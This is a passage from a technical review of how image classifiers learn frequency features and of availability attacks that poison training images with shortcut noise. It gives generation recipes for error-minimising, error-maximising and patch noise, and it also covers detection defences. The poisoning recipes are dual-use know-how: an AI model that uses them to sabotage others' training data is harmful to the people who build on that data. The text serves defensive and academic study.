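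At similar cut-offs, Jo and Bengio's network reached about 94% accuracy on unfiltered images, and Wang and colleagues' network reached about 75%. The training probably accounts for most of the difference. Jo and Bengio used a far deeper network and randomly cropped and flipped the training images, while Wang and colleagues used a basic procedure with a small, fixed step size. The filter is unlikely to be the reason, because Wang and colleagues' network reached only 77% even with a radius of 16, which keeps about 78% of the coefficients.

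Wang and colleagues also tracked the order in which networks learn frequencies. After one epoch, a network trained on the true labels already classified around 40% of the training images correctly from frequencies within a radius of 4. They then shuffled the labels, which forces a network to memorise each image separately. This network learned almost nothing from those lowest frequencies and needed 300 epochs to reach a training accuracy similar to the first network's after 100. Both runs used the same architecture and photographs, so these are not enough to produce a preference for low frequencies. Wang and colleagues conjecture that networks learn low frequencies first because these are more reliably connected with the true labels and so reduce the error fastest. If so, a class-wise pattern at any frequency could compete with low frequencies, since its connection with the label is perfect.

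### Where trained networks are sensitive

Work on adversarial examples measures how easily a change at a given frequency alters a trained network's prediction, which is a different property from what the network learns and when. Guo and colleagues, whose method for generating smooth noise is described in the first section, added random noise of equal size to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The noise changed a ResNet-50's predictions most often when it was confined to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, and least often when it could include every frequency. Restricting an existing attack to low frequencies reduced its number of queries to about a quarter.

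Guo and colleagues also ran an attack with full access to the network. Restricted to the lowest eighth of the frequency range, it still succeeded on every image, but its perturbations had about 2.5 times the mean squared error of unrestricted ones. Random search therefore finds damaging perturbations easily among low frequencies, though the smallest damaging perturbations also use higher frequencies. The smaller search space alone doesn't explain the advantage of low frequencies, because *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* finds an improvement only when its masks keep them.

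In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether a network's sensitivity to particular frequencies comes from the network or the data. They measured the *margin*, the L2 norm of the smallest perturbation in a given frequency band that changes the network's prediction, so a small margin means high sensitivity. Margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones for MNIST and ImageNet, but much more even across the spectrum for CIFAR-10.

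The researchers then swapped the low- and high-frequency cosine coefficients of every image and trained new networks on the results. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, where the information now was. The researchers concluded that the data cause the pattern of margins. But the new margins did not exactly mirror the old ones, so the architecture may also have some influence.

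The even margins for CIFAR-10, the usual dataset for perturbations of training images, suggest that networks trained on it use features from the whole spectrum. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) similarly reports that even within the lower half of the spectrum, both the lower and the higher frequencies contribute on CIFAR-10.

In the low-pass test in *Hold me tight!*, an ordinarily trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with many connections between layers, classified only 27.45% of low-pass CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 76.63% for Jo and Bengio's ResNet. But Ortiz-Jiménez's team used a stronger filter, which kept the lowest 16 of 32 cosine coefficients in each direction. These coefficients are numbered in half-waves, so the cut-off was about 8 full waves across the image, compared with 11 for Jo and Bengio. The architectures and training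 procedures also differed. When the team trained the DenseNet on low-pass images from the start, it reached 89.67% on ordinary test images, about three points below the ordinarily trained network, much as Jo and Bengio's network had.

Small changes to training images can also affect a network's margins at frequencies the changes barely alter. *Hold me tight!* examines adversarial training, which alters each training image to mislead the current network and then trains the network on the altered version. On CIFAR-10, these alterations had almost all their energy at low frequencies, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. The frequency content of a perturbation therefore does not reliably predict which features a network will stop using.

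### Features that differ only in frequency

In a photograph, low frequencies differ from high ones in strength and in how well they predict the label. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, removed both differences with artificial 32×32 greyscale images of the form

$$x=\epsilon\,y\,v+w$$

Here y is the label (+1 or −1), v is a single wave of unit length, and w is random noise with no component along v. The sign of the wave determines the label exactly. Every version of the task is linearly separable (a weighted sum of the pixels solves it), and the versions differ only in the frequency and direction of the wave.

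The study trained several convolutional networks on 10,000 images for each wave. With strong noise, all except LeNet, a small early design, reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, but their accuracy on new images depended heavily on the wave. For some waves, even the large DenseNet did worse than logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. With weak noise, the networks took many more training steps for some waves than for others. Since the waves were equally strong and predictive, the architecture and its training must have caused the difference.

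The researchers traced much of the difference in accuracy across frequencies to pooling. Removing the pooling layers made accuracy much more even. Pooling that averages neighbouring values acts as a low-pass filter. Keeping only some of the averages also makes some frequencies indistinguishable from others, so noise at one frequency can hide a feature at another.

Pooling can slow learning even where it destroys no information. In a simplified linear network, the researchers relate the speed to the ratio

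$$\zeta(\ell)=\frac{\epsilon^2 m_\ell^2}{\sigma^2\max_k m_k^2}$$

where m_ℓ is the fraction of the wave at frequency ℓ that survives the averaging and σ is the strength of the noise. Averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels in one dimension leaves the lowest frequency intact (m = 1), multiplies a wave halfway up the spectrum by about 0.71, and removes the highest (m = 0). The ratio for the middle wave is therefore half that for the lowest. When the ratio is small, the strongly curved error surface created by the noise makes training oscillate, which slows it down.

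This mechanism favours low frequencies, but complete networks don't follow a simple order from low to high. An architecture's *neural anisotropy directions*, or NADs, are a ranked list of patterns, starting with the one it uses most readily to separate classes. They can be estimated before training by measuring how sensitive the outputs of many randomly initialised networks are to each input direction. The first NADs of a ResNet-18 combine several separate spikes in the frequency spectrum, and those of a DenseNet-121 don't run steadily from low to high frequency. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) describes a later proposal by Movahedi and colleagues that NADs roughly persist through training.

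In a further experiment, the team planted a label signal in every CIFAR-10 training image, so that a ResNet-18 could use either the photograph or the signal to classify it. They replaced the image's content along two consecutive NADs in each colour channel with +0.05 or −0.05. This gives six signs and 64 possible combinations, more than enough for ten classes. Accuracy on clean test images was very low when the signal lay along the first NADs, but almost as high as usual when it lay along the last.

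The planted signal had the same strength and predicted the label perfectly in every case, so these properties alone don't determine whether a network uses it instead of the photograph. It also matters how readily the architecture uses the signal. Applying this result to other training perturbations calls for caution, because the researchers replaced the image content along the chosen directions, whereas an added pattern has to compete with the existing content. They also measured accuracy only after training, so the experiment supports their explanation that the network settles on the most accessible features but doesn't show the order in which it learned them.

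The team also reversed the order of the NADs in the training and test images of CIFAR-10. This rotation loses no information, and the networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images fell significantly. The result is compatible with *Hold me tight!*, where the margins changed with the data when the frequencies were swapped, because a network can adapt to high-frequency information and still learn it less well. The margins show which features a network uses at the end of training, while the accuracy in the NAD experiment shows how well it learns from features in an unfavourable position.

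A network can also rely on a complicated feature instead of a simple one if the simple one is small enough. In another test in *Hold me tight!*, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues generated points with 100 coordinates, two of which predicted the label. Along the first, the two classes sat on opposite sides of zero, separated by a small gap. Along the second, they alternated in bands 10 units apart. When the gap was below 0.4, a fully connected network relied on the bands and almost ignored the first coordinate, although spectral bias would favour it because the label changes only once along it. Once the gap exceeded 1, the network switched abruptly to the simpler rule.

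### Spatial range and order of interaction

Xiao (2021), in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, proposes a theory that combines locality with a third kind of frequency, a function's degree, which is the number of input values it multiplies together, counting repeats. For example, x₀x₈ has degree 2 but combines distant inputs, while x₆x₇(x₆²−x₇²) has degree 4 but combines only two neighbours. A very wide fully connected network needs on the order of d^r examples to learn a function of degree r with d inputs, regardless of the distance between them. With ten inputs, it would need about 100 examples for the first function and 10,000 for the second.

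Convolution changes this because early layers combine neighbouring inputs, while only later layers combine distant ones. Xiao gives each function a *learning index*, the sum of a frequency index for the degree of the interaction and a spatial index for the distance between its parts. He computes the spatial index from the shortest tree of connections that joins the interacting inputs to the network's output. Networks learn functions with a lower learning index first. A suitable deep convolutional network can learn the two example functions with about the same amount of data and computation, but no network covered by the theory can learn arbitrary interactions that are both long-range and high-degree with a fixed amount of data and computation.

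The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, a very large number of inputs, and data drawn from a product of spheres. It also assumes the kernel stays fixed, so the network doesn't learn new features as practical networks do. Xiao acknowledges this limitation and reports supporting experiments on networks of ordinary width.

His theory is relevant to training perturbations, but it doesn't distinguish smooth patterns from rough ones. A rule that detects a fixed pattern by taking a weighted sum of pixels has degree 1, whether the weights form a smooth blotch or a checkerboard. Recognising a cat presumably requires interactions between pixels, and so a higher degree. The theory is therefore a reason to expect a network to learn an added pattern before the object, but not to expect low-frequency patterns to have an advantage over high-frequency ones.

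### Frequency shortcuts in ordinary training

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, tested whether classifiers always learn low image frequencies first. They divided the spectrum into four bands and generated four datasets of 32×32 images, with four classes per dataset. In each dataset, one class contained waves from a single band, two classes lacked that band, and the last used all four bands. A ResNet-18 generally learned the single-band class first, within 500 training steps, even when that band was the highest.

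This seems to conflict with the evidence that architecture makes some frequencies harder to learn, but both results are compatible if a sufficiently distinctive feature can overcome an architecture's preference. The *Neural Anisotropy Directions* experiments used a single weak wave hidden in noise, whereas the single-band class differed from the others across whole regions of the spectrum. It contained one band and lacked three others, so the network had several ways to identify it. The single-band experiment also compared classes within each dataset, so it doesn't establish that networks learn high and low bands equally fast.

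The researchers found a similar pattern in ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On average, humming bird images had less energy than those of other classes at almost every frequency, while zebra images had more at middle and high frequencies. In the first 1,200 training steps, the network correctly identified a larger share of the humming birds than of most other classes, and its "zebra" answers were correct more often than its answers for most other classes. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) gives a possible reason. In its experiments, simple networks learned first from the amplitudes of the waves (their strength) and only later from their phases (how they line up to form edges and shapes). Humming birds and zebras differ from the other classes in amplitude, so a network could start to recognise them before it learned much about their shapes.

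Wang and colleagues then looked for *frequency shortcuts*, small sets of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a particular class. They removed one frequency at a time, measured how much the error rose, and kept only the 5% that mattered most for the class. A trained network could still recognise container ships and Siamese cats from these frequencies. When they filtered pictures of other classes in the same way, the network tended to label them as container ships or Siamese cats. The shortcuts arose from ordinary differences between photographs, without anyone planting them, and could correspond to texture, shape or colour. Neither larger networks nor common forms of augmentation fully prevented them.

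## 2021: perturbed training sets and the shortcut explanation

In 2021, Huang and colleagues perturbed every training image in CIFAR-10 to make it easier to classify, while Fowl and colleagues did so to make it harder. Training on the perturbed images cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from about 95% to 19.93% with Huang's method and 6.25% with Fowl's. Later work attributed both results to the network learning shortcuts.

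### Error-minimising noise

A network changes its weights only as far as its errors require. Huang and colleagues reasoned that if a perturbation brings the error on an image close to zero, the network has almost nothing left to correct and should learn little from the picture. They therefore looked for weights θ and perturbations δ that together minimise the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

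The calculation starts with an untrained surrogate ResNet-18 and alternates between two stages. First, the surrogate takes ten ordinary training steps on the perturbed images. Then its weights stay fixed while each image goes through 20 steps of

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f_\theta(x'_t),y))\big)$$

For each colour value, the gradient ∇ gives the direction of change that would raise the loss. The formula moves the value a fixed distance α in the opposite direction, and Π_ε cuts the total change back to the budget if it exceeds it. α is a tenth of the 8/255 budget, so ten steps in one direction reach it. The two stages repeat until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed training images.

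Huang and colleagues note that the surrogate must train only briefly between updates. This is probably because it learns very little about cats or trucks in ten steps. The second stage then strengthens whatever faint pattern the surrogate already associates with a label, and the next ten training steps strengthen that association.

Class-wise noise uses one pattern per class, updated on each of the class's images in turn. It reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42%, compared with 19.93% for sample-wise noise. Three other convolutional networks scored between 13% and 29%, although the surrogate was a ResNet-18.

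Even random class-wise noise had some effect. When Huang and colleagues gave each class a fixed pattern of independent random values, the network learned useful content for about fifteen epochs before its accuracy collapsed, so stopping training early could avoid the collapse. They also pasted smaller patches of class-wise error-minimising noise at random places in the images. A 16×16 patch still reduced accuracy to 19.19%, but an 8×8 patch left it at 87.23%.

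### Error-maximising noise

Fowl and colleagues used ordinary adversarial examples as training images. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean data, froze its weights, and then applied the same kind of update to the images, but with the sign reversed so that each step raised the network's loss instead of lowering it. They took 250 steps per image and included random alterations of the kind used in training in the calculation.

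In a second version, each class had a fixed target. The perturbations might push every dog image towards "cat", for example, by minimising the loss for that wrong label. On CIFAR-10 this worked about as well as the first version, reducing accuracy to 7.25%. On ImageNet it worked far better, reducing accuracy to 1.45%, compared with 36.63% for the first version. Fowl and colleagues suggest that, without fixed targets, the perturbations pushed ImageNet's 1,000 classes towards only a few others and so did little to tell them apart.

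Huang's team had also tried sample-wise error-maximising noise and found that it did not prevent learning. They used only 20 steps, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

The trained network classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without their perturbations. In the targeted version, a network trained on dogs perturbed towards "cat" labelled clean cats as dogs. The perturbations contained features of cats that people could not see, and the network had learned to associate these features with the label "dog". When Fowl and colleagues relabelled the perturbed images with the frozen network's incorrect predictions, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

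### Why opposite objectives have the same effect

One method minimises its surrogate's error, while the other maximises the error of a different surrogate. The learner's network starts from new weights, so it has not learned either surrogate's associations between patterns and classes. In both cases, it trains on images whose perturbations correlate with their labels. Error-minimising noise is associated with the correct label from the start. The frozen network associates error-maximising noise with the wrong class, such as "cat", but if that noise always appears on dogs, a new network can use it to recognise dogs.

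The methods differ in their effect on clean images. If a network relies on a shortcut, its accuracy should fall towards the 10% expected from guessing when the shortcut is missing. If it has instead learned to link features of real cats to a particular wrong answer, it will still find those features in clean photographs of cats and give that answer. Accuracy can therefore fall below 10%, which the absence of a shortcut alone doesn't explain.

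Huang and colleagues saw an explicit connection only between class-wise noise and the label. They thought sample-wise noise worked by making each image so easy that the network learned nothing from it. Later measurements showed that their sample-wise noise also predicts the label almost perfectly.

### Hand-designed shortcuts

Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, planted such connections directly, without a surrogate. They tried three designs:

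- **Bright pixels.** For each class k, they drew a random mask Δ_k of zeros and ones and set the marked values to full brightness, x′ = (1−Δ_k)⊙x + Δ_k·x_max, where ⊙ multiplies value by value. At the weakest setting they describe, the mask changes about 22 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.
- **Watermarks.** They blended a handwritten digit into each image to give the number of its class. Every airplane received a 0, but the handwriting varied from image to image.
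- **Brightness.** They placed 32 overlapping squares at random for each class and made the pixels in each square 10% lighter or darker. The same mask multiplied all images of a class.

A ResNet-18 scored above 70% after training on clean CIFAR-10 images and at most about 40% after training on any of the three altered versions. On ImageNet, bright pixels and watermarks kept accuracy below 30%, compared with more than 50% on clean data. The network fitted up to 90% of the ImageNet training images that carried bright pixels, so it had learned the pixels instead of the objects.

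These results are weaker evidence than those of Huang and Fowl, because the networks trained on clean images scored far below the usual 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The changes to the images are also larger. A single square can darken a white pixel by more than 25 of the 255 steps, about three times the usual limit, and a pixel can go from black to full brightness. The brightness pattern stopped working under strong augmentation, and Evtimov and colleagues recommended making it more visible to compensate. Still, the watermarks show that a shortcut can change shape from image to image, as long as the network can recognise it easily.

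### Linear models can read the perturbations

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, asked what the calculated perturbations have in common. They separated the perturbations from the images, scaled each to unit length and gave it the label of its image. They then fitted two simple models to the labelled perturbations, a linear model and a two-layer network with 30 hidden units.

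Yu and colleagues tested Huang's and Fowl's noise along with DeepConfuse, which trains a network to generate perturbations, and NTGA, which approximates the learner's training with the theory of very wide networks. The table's last column gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the perturbed set. The figure for the targeted version of Fowl's noise is Fowl's own, and the column's other figures come from Yu's comparison.

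| Input to the simple models | Linear model | Two-layer network | ResNet-18 on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% | 94.69% |
| DeepConfuse | 100% | 100% | 28.77% |
| NTGA | 100% | 100% | 33.29% |
| Error-minimising | 100% | 100% | 19.93% |
| Error-maximising, untargeted | 91.5% | 99.9% | 6.25% |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 100% | 100% | 7.25% |

Memorisation can't explain these scores, even though the simple models were tested on the perturbations they had been fitted to. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a linear model can typically split only about 6,100 randomly labelled points into two groups, and there were 50,000 perturbations. The surrogates' use of ReLU, a function that makes a network's output piecewise linear, doesn't explain the scores either. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function in the surrogates for error-minimising and error-maximising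 noise, and linear models still fitted at least 92.7% of the new perturbations.

The perturbations are therefore linearly separable or nearly so, although none of the methods was designed to make them so. But the degree of separability doesn't predict how much harm they do, since the least separable noise in the table produced the lowest accuracy. That result fits Fowl's evidence that this noise also contains misleading features of real objects.

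### Separable noise without a surrogate

To find out whether separability alone is enough, Yu and colleagues built noise that had this property by construction. Their algorithm uses a hypercube, the equivalent of a square or cube in more dimensions. The pseudocode describes images with one value per pixel, and for a 32×32 image it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into 8×8 patches, with one extra row and column to spare. This gives a 5×5 grid, so each noise image starts as a point with 25 coordinates.
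2. Assign each class its own corner of a 25-dimensional hypercube. For every image, draw a random point near the corner of its class. A random matrix, different for each class, stretches and tilts the cloud of points.
3. Copy each coordinate 64 times to fill an 8×8 patch. Join the patches into a 40×40 pattern and crop it to 32×32.
4. Scale the pattern to the chosen L2 norm and add it to an image of the same class.

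If the hypercube is large compared with the clouds, a flat boundary can separate any two classes, just as a straight line can separate clusters at two corners of a square. The noise is sample-wise, since every image has its own point, but images of the same class receive similar patterns.

Yu and colleagues allowed a root-mean-square change of 6/255. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is an L2 norm of about 1.30, which is lower than the 1.74 produced by changing every value by 8/255. Individual patches may still change by more than 8/255.

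A ResNet-18 trained on these images with cropping and flipping reached 13.54% on the clean CIFAR-10 test set. Its test accuracy stayed low throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped much. The table gives results for other datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its ranges cover ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121.

| Dataset | Classes | ResNet-18, clean training | ResNet-18, perturbed training | Range over four networks |
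|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 96.2% | 8.0% | 7.8–18.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.7% | 13.5% | 10.6–28.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.8% | 9.0% | 7.6–10.9% |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 79.7% | 11.0% | 10.7–14.7% |

Random guessing among 100 classes gives 1% accuracy, so the networks in the last two rows still learned something about the pictures. Huang's class-wise noise left a ResNet-18 with only 3.95% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

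The algorithm generated synthetic noise for each dataset in less than three seconds, without a graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, generating error-minimising noise took about 3,500 seconds and error-maximising noise about 4,100. The synthetic noise also remained more effective than error-minimising noise under four stronger forms of augmentation. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, restored the most accuracy, raising it to 39.5% with the synthetic noise and 57.4% with error-minimising noise.

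### Is separability sufficient?

Yu and colleagues concluded that linear separability is a sufficient condition for an availability attack to succeed, but one of their experiments contradicts this. They omitted the copying step and generated points with one coordinate for each value in the image. This noise was built to be linearly separable, like the patched version, but its neighbouring pixels were unrelated. When they trained with cropping and flipping, test accuracy remained high on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

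Cropping shifts the pattern by a few pixels. A one-pixel sideways shift of 8×8 patches leaves seven of every eight pixels with their old value, so the shifted pattern has a correlation of about 0.875 with the original. After a four-pixel shift, the correlation is still about 0.5. If every pixel has an independent value, even a one-pixel shift reduces the correlation to about zero. Flipping is less of a problem because it adds only one mirrored version of each pattern.

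Yu and colleagues suggest that the copying helps because it gives the noise *local correlation*, meaning that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, as they do in natural images. But uniform 8×8 patches also contain mostly low frequencies, while independent pixel values spread over the whole spectrum, so the ablation can't show whether the network prefers local features or low frequencies. The patches may also help simply because they survive the shifts from cropping. The experiment didn't include a run without cropping, which would have helped to isolate this effect.

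Earlier evidence also counts against the idea that separability is sufficient. The six-sign signals that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 were just as separable as Yu's noise, since each combination of signs is a corner of a six-dimensional hypercube. But they did little harm along the directions that a ResNet-18 uses least readily. The size of the perturbations also matters, because shrinking them all a thousandfold would leave them exactly as separable but with little effect on a network.

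A more careful version of Yu's claim would require the classes to be easy to separate in the perturbed images after the learner has augmented them. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) provide evidence for this version in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. They fitted linear models to whole perturbed images at several perturbation budgets. For patch noise with 16 squares, the share of training images that a linear model could classify correctly rose from 46.53% with no perturbation to 67.85% at 1/255, 89.06% at 2/255 and 99.87% at 8/255. They also found that ordinary cropping and flipping can easily destroy linear separability, but that a two-layer network still fits the perturbed images well. It is therefore more accurate to describe the perturbed images as easy for a small network to fit after augmentation than as linearly separable.

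Local correlation isn't necessary either. Huang's random class-wise noise had none, yet it eventually stopped a network from learning even with cropping and flipping. Every image of a class carried the same pattern in that experiment, so the network had thousands of copies to learn from. Yu's noise varied within each class, and the patches are best seen as making such a varying pattern much easier to learn.

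From June 2022 onwards, researchers tested whether separability is *necessary*. One early exception is the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), which keeps the loss low even under adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues found that a linear model could correctly classify only 78.49% of CIFAR-10 images perturbed with this noise, although a two-layer network classified 99.41%.

### Detection by simple models

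The learner can easily detect a pattern that is easy for a network to find. Zhu and colleagues turned Yu's measurement into a test for perturbed datasets. The learner trains a linear or two-layer network on the data and treats the set as perturbed if training accuracy exceeds 70%. Clean photographs are too complicated for such small models, which correctly classified only 46.53% (linear) and 57.33% (two-layer) of clean CIFAR-10 images.

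Zhu and colleagues compared six kinds of perturbation. Linear models detected all six on CIFAR-10 but missed two on CIFAR-100, where error-maximising noise raised their score only from 31.71% to 37.41%. A two-layer network detected this noise, scoring 83.34% on the same images. A three-layer network would be less useful because it can also fit clean images well.

Their theory explains how a linear model can detect faint class-wise noise. Suppose each value of class k's pattern v_k is randomly +ε or −ε, and the model uses v_k itself as the weights for class k. Adding v_k to an image then raises its score for class k by dε², where d is the number of values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this is 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3.02. The patterns of other classes match v_k at about half the positions and have the opposite sign at the rest, so adding v_k barely changes the scores for those classes. This model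 classified 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed training images correctly.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that, for N images and C classes, the perturbed set is linearly separable with probability at least

$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right)$$

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, this bound is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. It becomes positive only at a budget of about 73/255, nine times the usual limit. For patch noise, the number of squares replaces d, so with 16 squares the bound is useless at any budget. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

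A second test trains a ResNet-18 on images with 0.5 added to or subtracted from every colour value, then measures its accuracy on unshifted held-out images from the same suspicious set. The shift disrupts the picture but leaves the planted pattern intact. With the subtraction, accuracy was 49.08% on clean data and at least 97.85% for each of the six perturbations. Accuracy still exceeded 70% when only 60% of the images carried a perturbation.

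The learner can also use the link between detectability and harm as a defence. Strong augmentation, which crops and resizes images, alters their colours and sometimes converts them to greyscale, made patch noise harder for the two-layer network to detect. It reduced that network's score to 35.20%, close to the 27.41% for clean images. The same augmentation made the noise much less harmful to a full network, raising its clean test accuracy from 19.86% to 77.20%.

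### Perturbations from a linear classifier

If a linear model can read the perturbations, it may also be able to create them. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), the surrogate is a single linear classifier. The researchers train it on clean images for 30 iterations, freeze it, and then update each perturbation for 30 steps to minimise

$$\lambda\,L_{CE}\big(f_{lin}(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{KL}\big(f_{lin}(x-\delta),\tfrac1k\mathbf 1\big)$$

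The first term, which has a weight of 0.9, makes the perturbation alone predict the correct label. The second makes the classifier's output on the altered image as close as possible to a uniform distribution over all k classes, so the image becomes less informative. The method then subtracts δ from the image instead of adding it, so the network can learn the label from the negative of the pattern.

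A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images, perturbed within a budget of 8/255, reached an accuracy of 12.77% on CIFAR-10, 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and 2.26% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Computing the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took 40.53 seconds, compared with 2.50 seconds for Yu's method and about 40,000 for Fowl's targeted version. In the same tests, accuracy with Yu's noise was 23.92% under cropping and flipping, well above the 13.54% that Yu's team reported. The comparison isn't quite even, since Liu and colleagues say they limited Yu's noise to an L2 norm of 1, against about 1.30 in the original experiment, while their own budget allows up to 1.74.

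The method's perturbations work on convolutional networks, even though it involves no convolution and doesn't impose patches or smoothness. A perturber therefore doesn't need to model convolution to exploit these networks, though weights fitted to photographs may still pass on some of the photographs' local correlation.

To test directly what the network had learned, Liu and colleagues also transferred perturbations to randomly chosen clean test images. The network predicted the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time, regardless of the image's content. For the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, the figure was only 17.97%, another sign that this noise works differently.

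They proposed the broader explanation that perturbations harm deep networks by making them behave more like linear models. They measured linearity with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel value once by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. The more linear a network is, the better this single step should work. A change of 1/255 reduced test accuracy by 44.4 points for a network trained on half clean and half perturbed images, compared with 28.0 points for a network trained on the clean half alone. All eight kinds of perturbation they tested increased the drop.

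However, a network that relies on patterns of at most 8/255 will be sensitive to changes of 1/255 whether or not it has become more linear. The attack can't distinguish these possibilities, so the result is clearer evidence of reliance on faint features than of linearisation.

The same study also contains evidence about when a network starts to treat perturbed images differently from clean ones. As a network trained on perturbed images, Liu and colleagues measured the similarity between the weight changes that those images and their clean versions would each produce. A similarity of 1 means that both would push the weights in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated.

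| Perturbation | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | −0.117 | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.125 |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.205 | −0.090 | 0.066 | −0.014 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.561 | 0.276 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.936 | 0.055 |

Liu and colleagues use the low similarities to explain why perturbed images do little harm when the learner also has clean ones. If the two directions are unrelated, the perturbed images neither help nor hinder learning from the clean images. Their proof assumes that the directions are unrelated throughout training, but this is not true in the early epochs.

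The values fluctuate, but the difference in the first epoch is large. Yu's noise had already changed what the network learned, while the network trained on images with error-maximising noise still learned almost the same things as it did from clean photographs. This fits a finding by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues that the noise behind the 6.25% result is less effective when the network trains for fewer epochs.

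## April 2022: coloured patches and low-frequency noise made to be learned fast

Early studies of perturbed training sets mostly reported a network's accuracy at the end of training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argued that the first few epochs matter more, because a learner can stop early and keep the best network. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of 25 perturbed versions of CIFAR-10 and found that the perturbations learned soonest tended to lead to the lowest peak test accuracy. Fourteen of the 25 versions used patch noise or low-frequency noise, which they designed as a first attempt at perturbations that networks learn quickly.

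They cited the 2020 experiments with circles and squares as evidence that convolutional networks favour local features. For low frequencies, they cited Guo's work on smooth adversarial noise and *Hold me tight!*. None of these studies recorded which of two competing patterns a network learned first, so the two noises both applied the supposed preferences and tested them.

### Building the noises

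Both noises are class-wise, so the recipe runs once for each of the ten classes. Patch noise with n patches, which the papers call "Regions" noise, takes three steps:

1. For each patch, draw three random bits, one each for red, green and blue.
2. Turn every 1 into +8/255 and every 0 into −8/255. The bits 1, 0, 1 add red and blue and remove green, which gives the patch a faint magenta tint.
3. Copy the three numbers over a square 32/√n pixels wide, and lay the squares side by side until they fill the 32×32 image.

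With four patches, each is 16 pixels wide, and with sixteen, each is 8 pixels wide. With 1,024, every pixel has its own colour, much as in the random class-wise noise that Huang's team had tried. The recipe makes an exception for two patches, which can't be square. It makes none for 128, although these can't be square either, because each would have to be 32/√128, or about 2.83, pixels wide. The researchers may have used rectangles of 4×2 pixels, but the paper gives no details.

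*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, calls Yu's copied patches nearly identical to the 16-patch noise, although Yu's patterns vary from image to image.

Low-frequency noise starts from cosine coefficients instead of pixels. For each colour, the researchers draw an n×n block G of Gaussian random numbers, put it in the low-frequency corner of a 32×32 grid, fill the rest with zeros and invert the transform:

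$$\delta_{r,c}=\sum_{a=0}^{n-1}\sum_{b=0}^{n-1}N_aN_b\,G_{a,b}\cos\frac{\pi(2r+1)a}{64}\cos\frac{\pi(2c+1)b}{64}$$

With a 2×2 block, G₀₀ sets an overall tint, G₀₁ makes it fade from side to side, G₁₀ makes it fade from top to bottom, and G₁₁ makes diagonally opposite corners alike. Larger blocks add higher-frequency waves, but even an 8×8 block uses only the 64 lowest-frequency coefficients of the 1,024 for each colour.

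The paper says that these perturbations stay within 8/255 but doesn't describe how. They must be shrunk somehow, because if the random numbers have a standard deviation of 1, a 2×2 block produces colour changes with a typical size of 16/255, and an 8×8 block about 64/255.

Zhu and colleagues later generated patch noise for CIFAR-10 in about 30 seconds, compared with about 90 minutes for sample-wise error-minimising noise, which needs a surrogate network.

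### Measuring speed and peak accuracy

The researchers trained each ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on batches of 128 images, with a learning rate (the size of the training steps) of 0.1 that dropped to 0.01 at epoch 50. They measured how fast each network learned by recording the first epoch after which the training loss was below 0.5.

The loss is cross-entropy, which for a single image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.30. If every image had a loss of 0.5, p would be about 0.61. The loss pushes up the score of the correct class with a strength of 1−p, which falls from 0.9 at the start to 0.39 at the 0.5 threshold, and to about 0.01 once the loss is 0.01. If a network reaches that point by using the planted patterns, the photographs have little further effect on its weights. *Autoregressive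 Perturbations* gives the same intuition, that a network uses a simple signal as a shortcut straight away but may extract useful content from the pictures before it learns a complicated signal.

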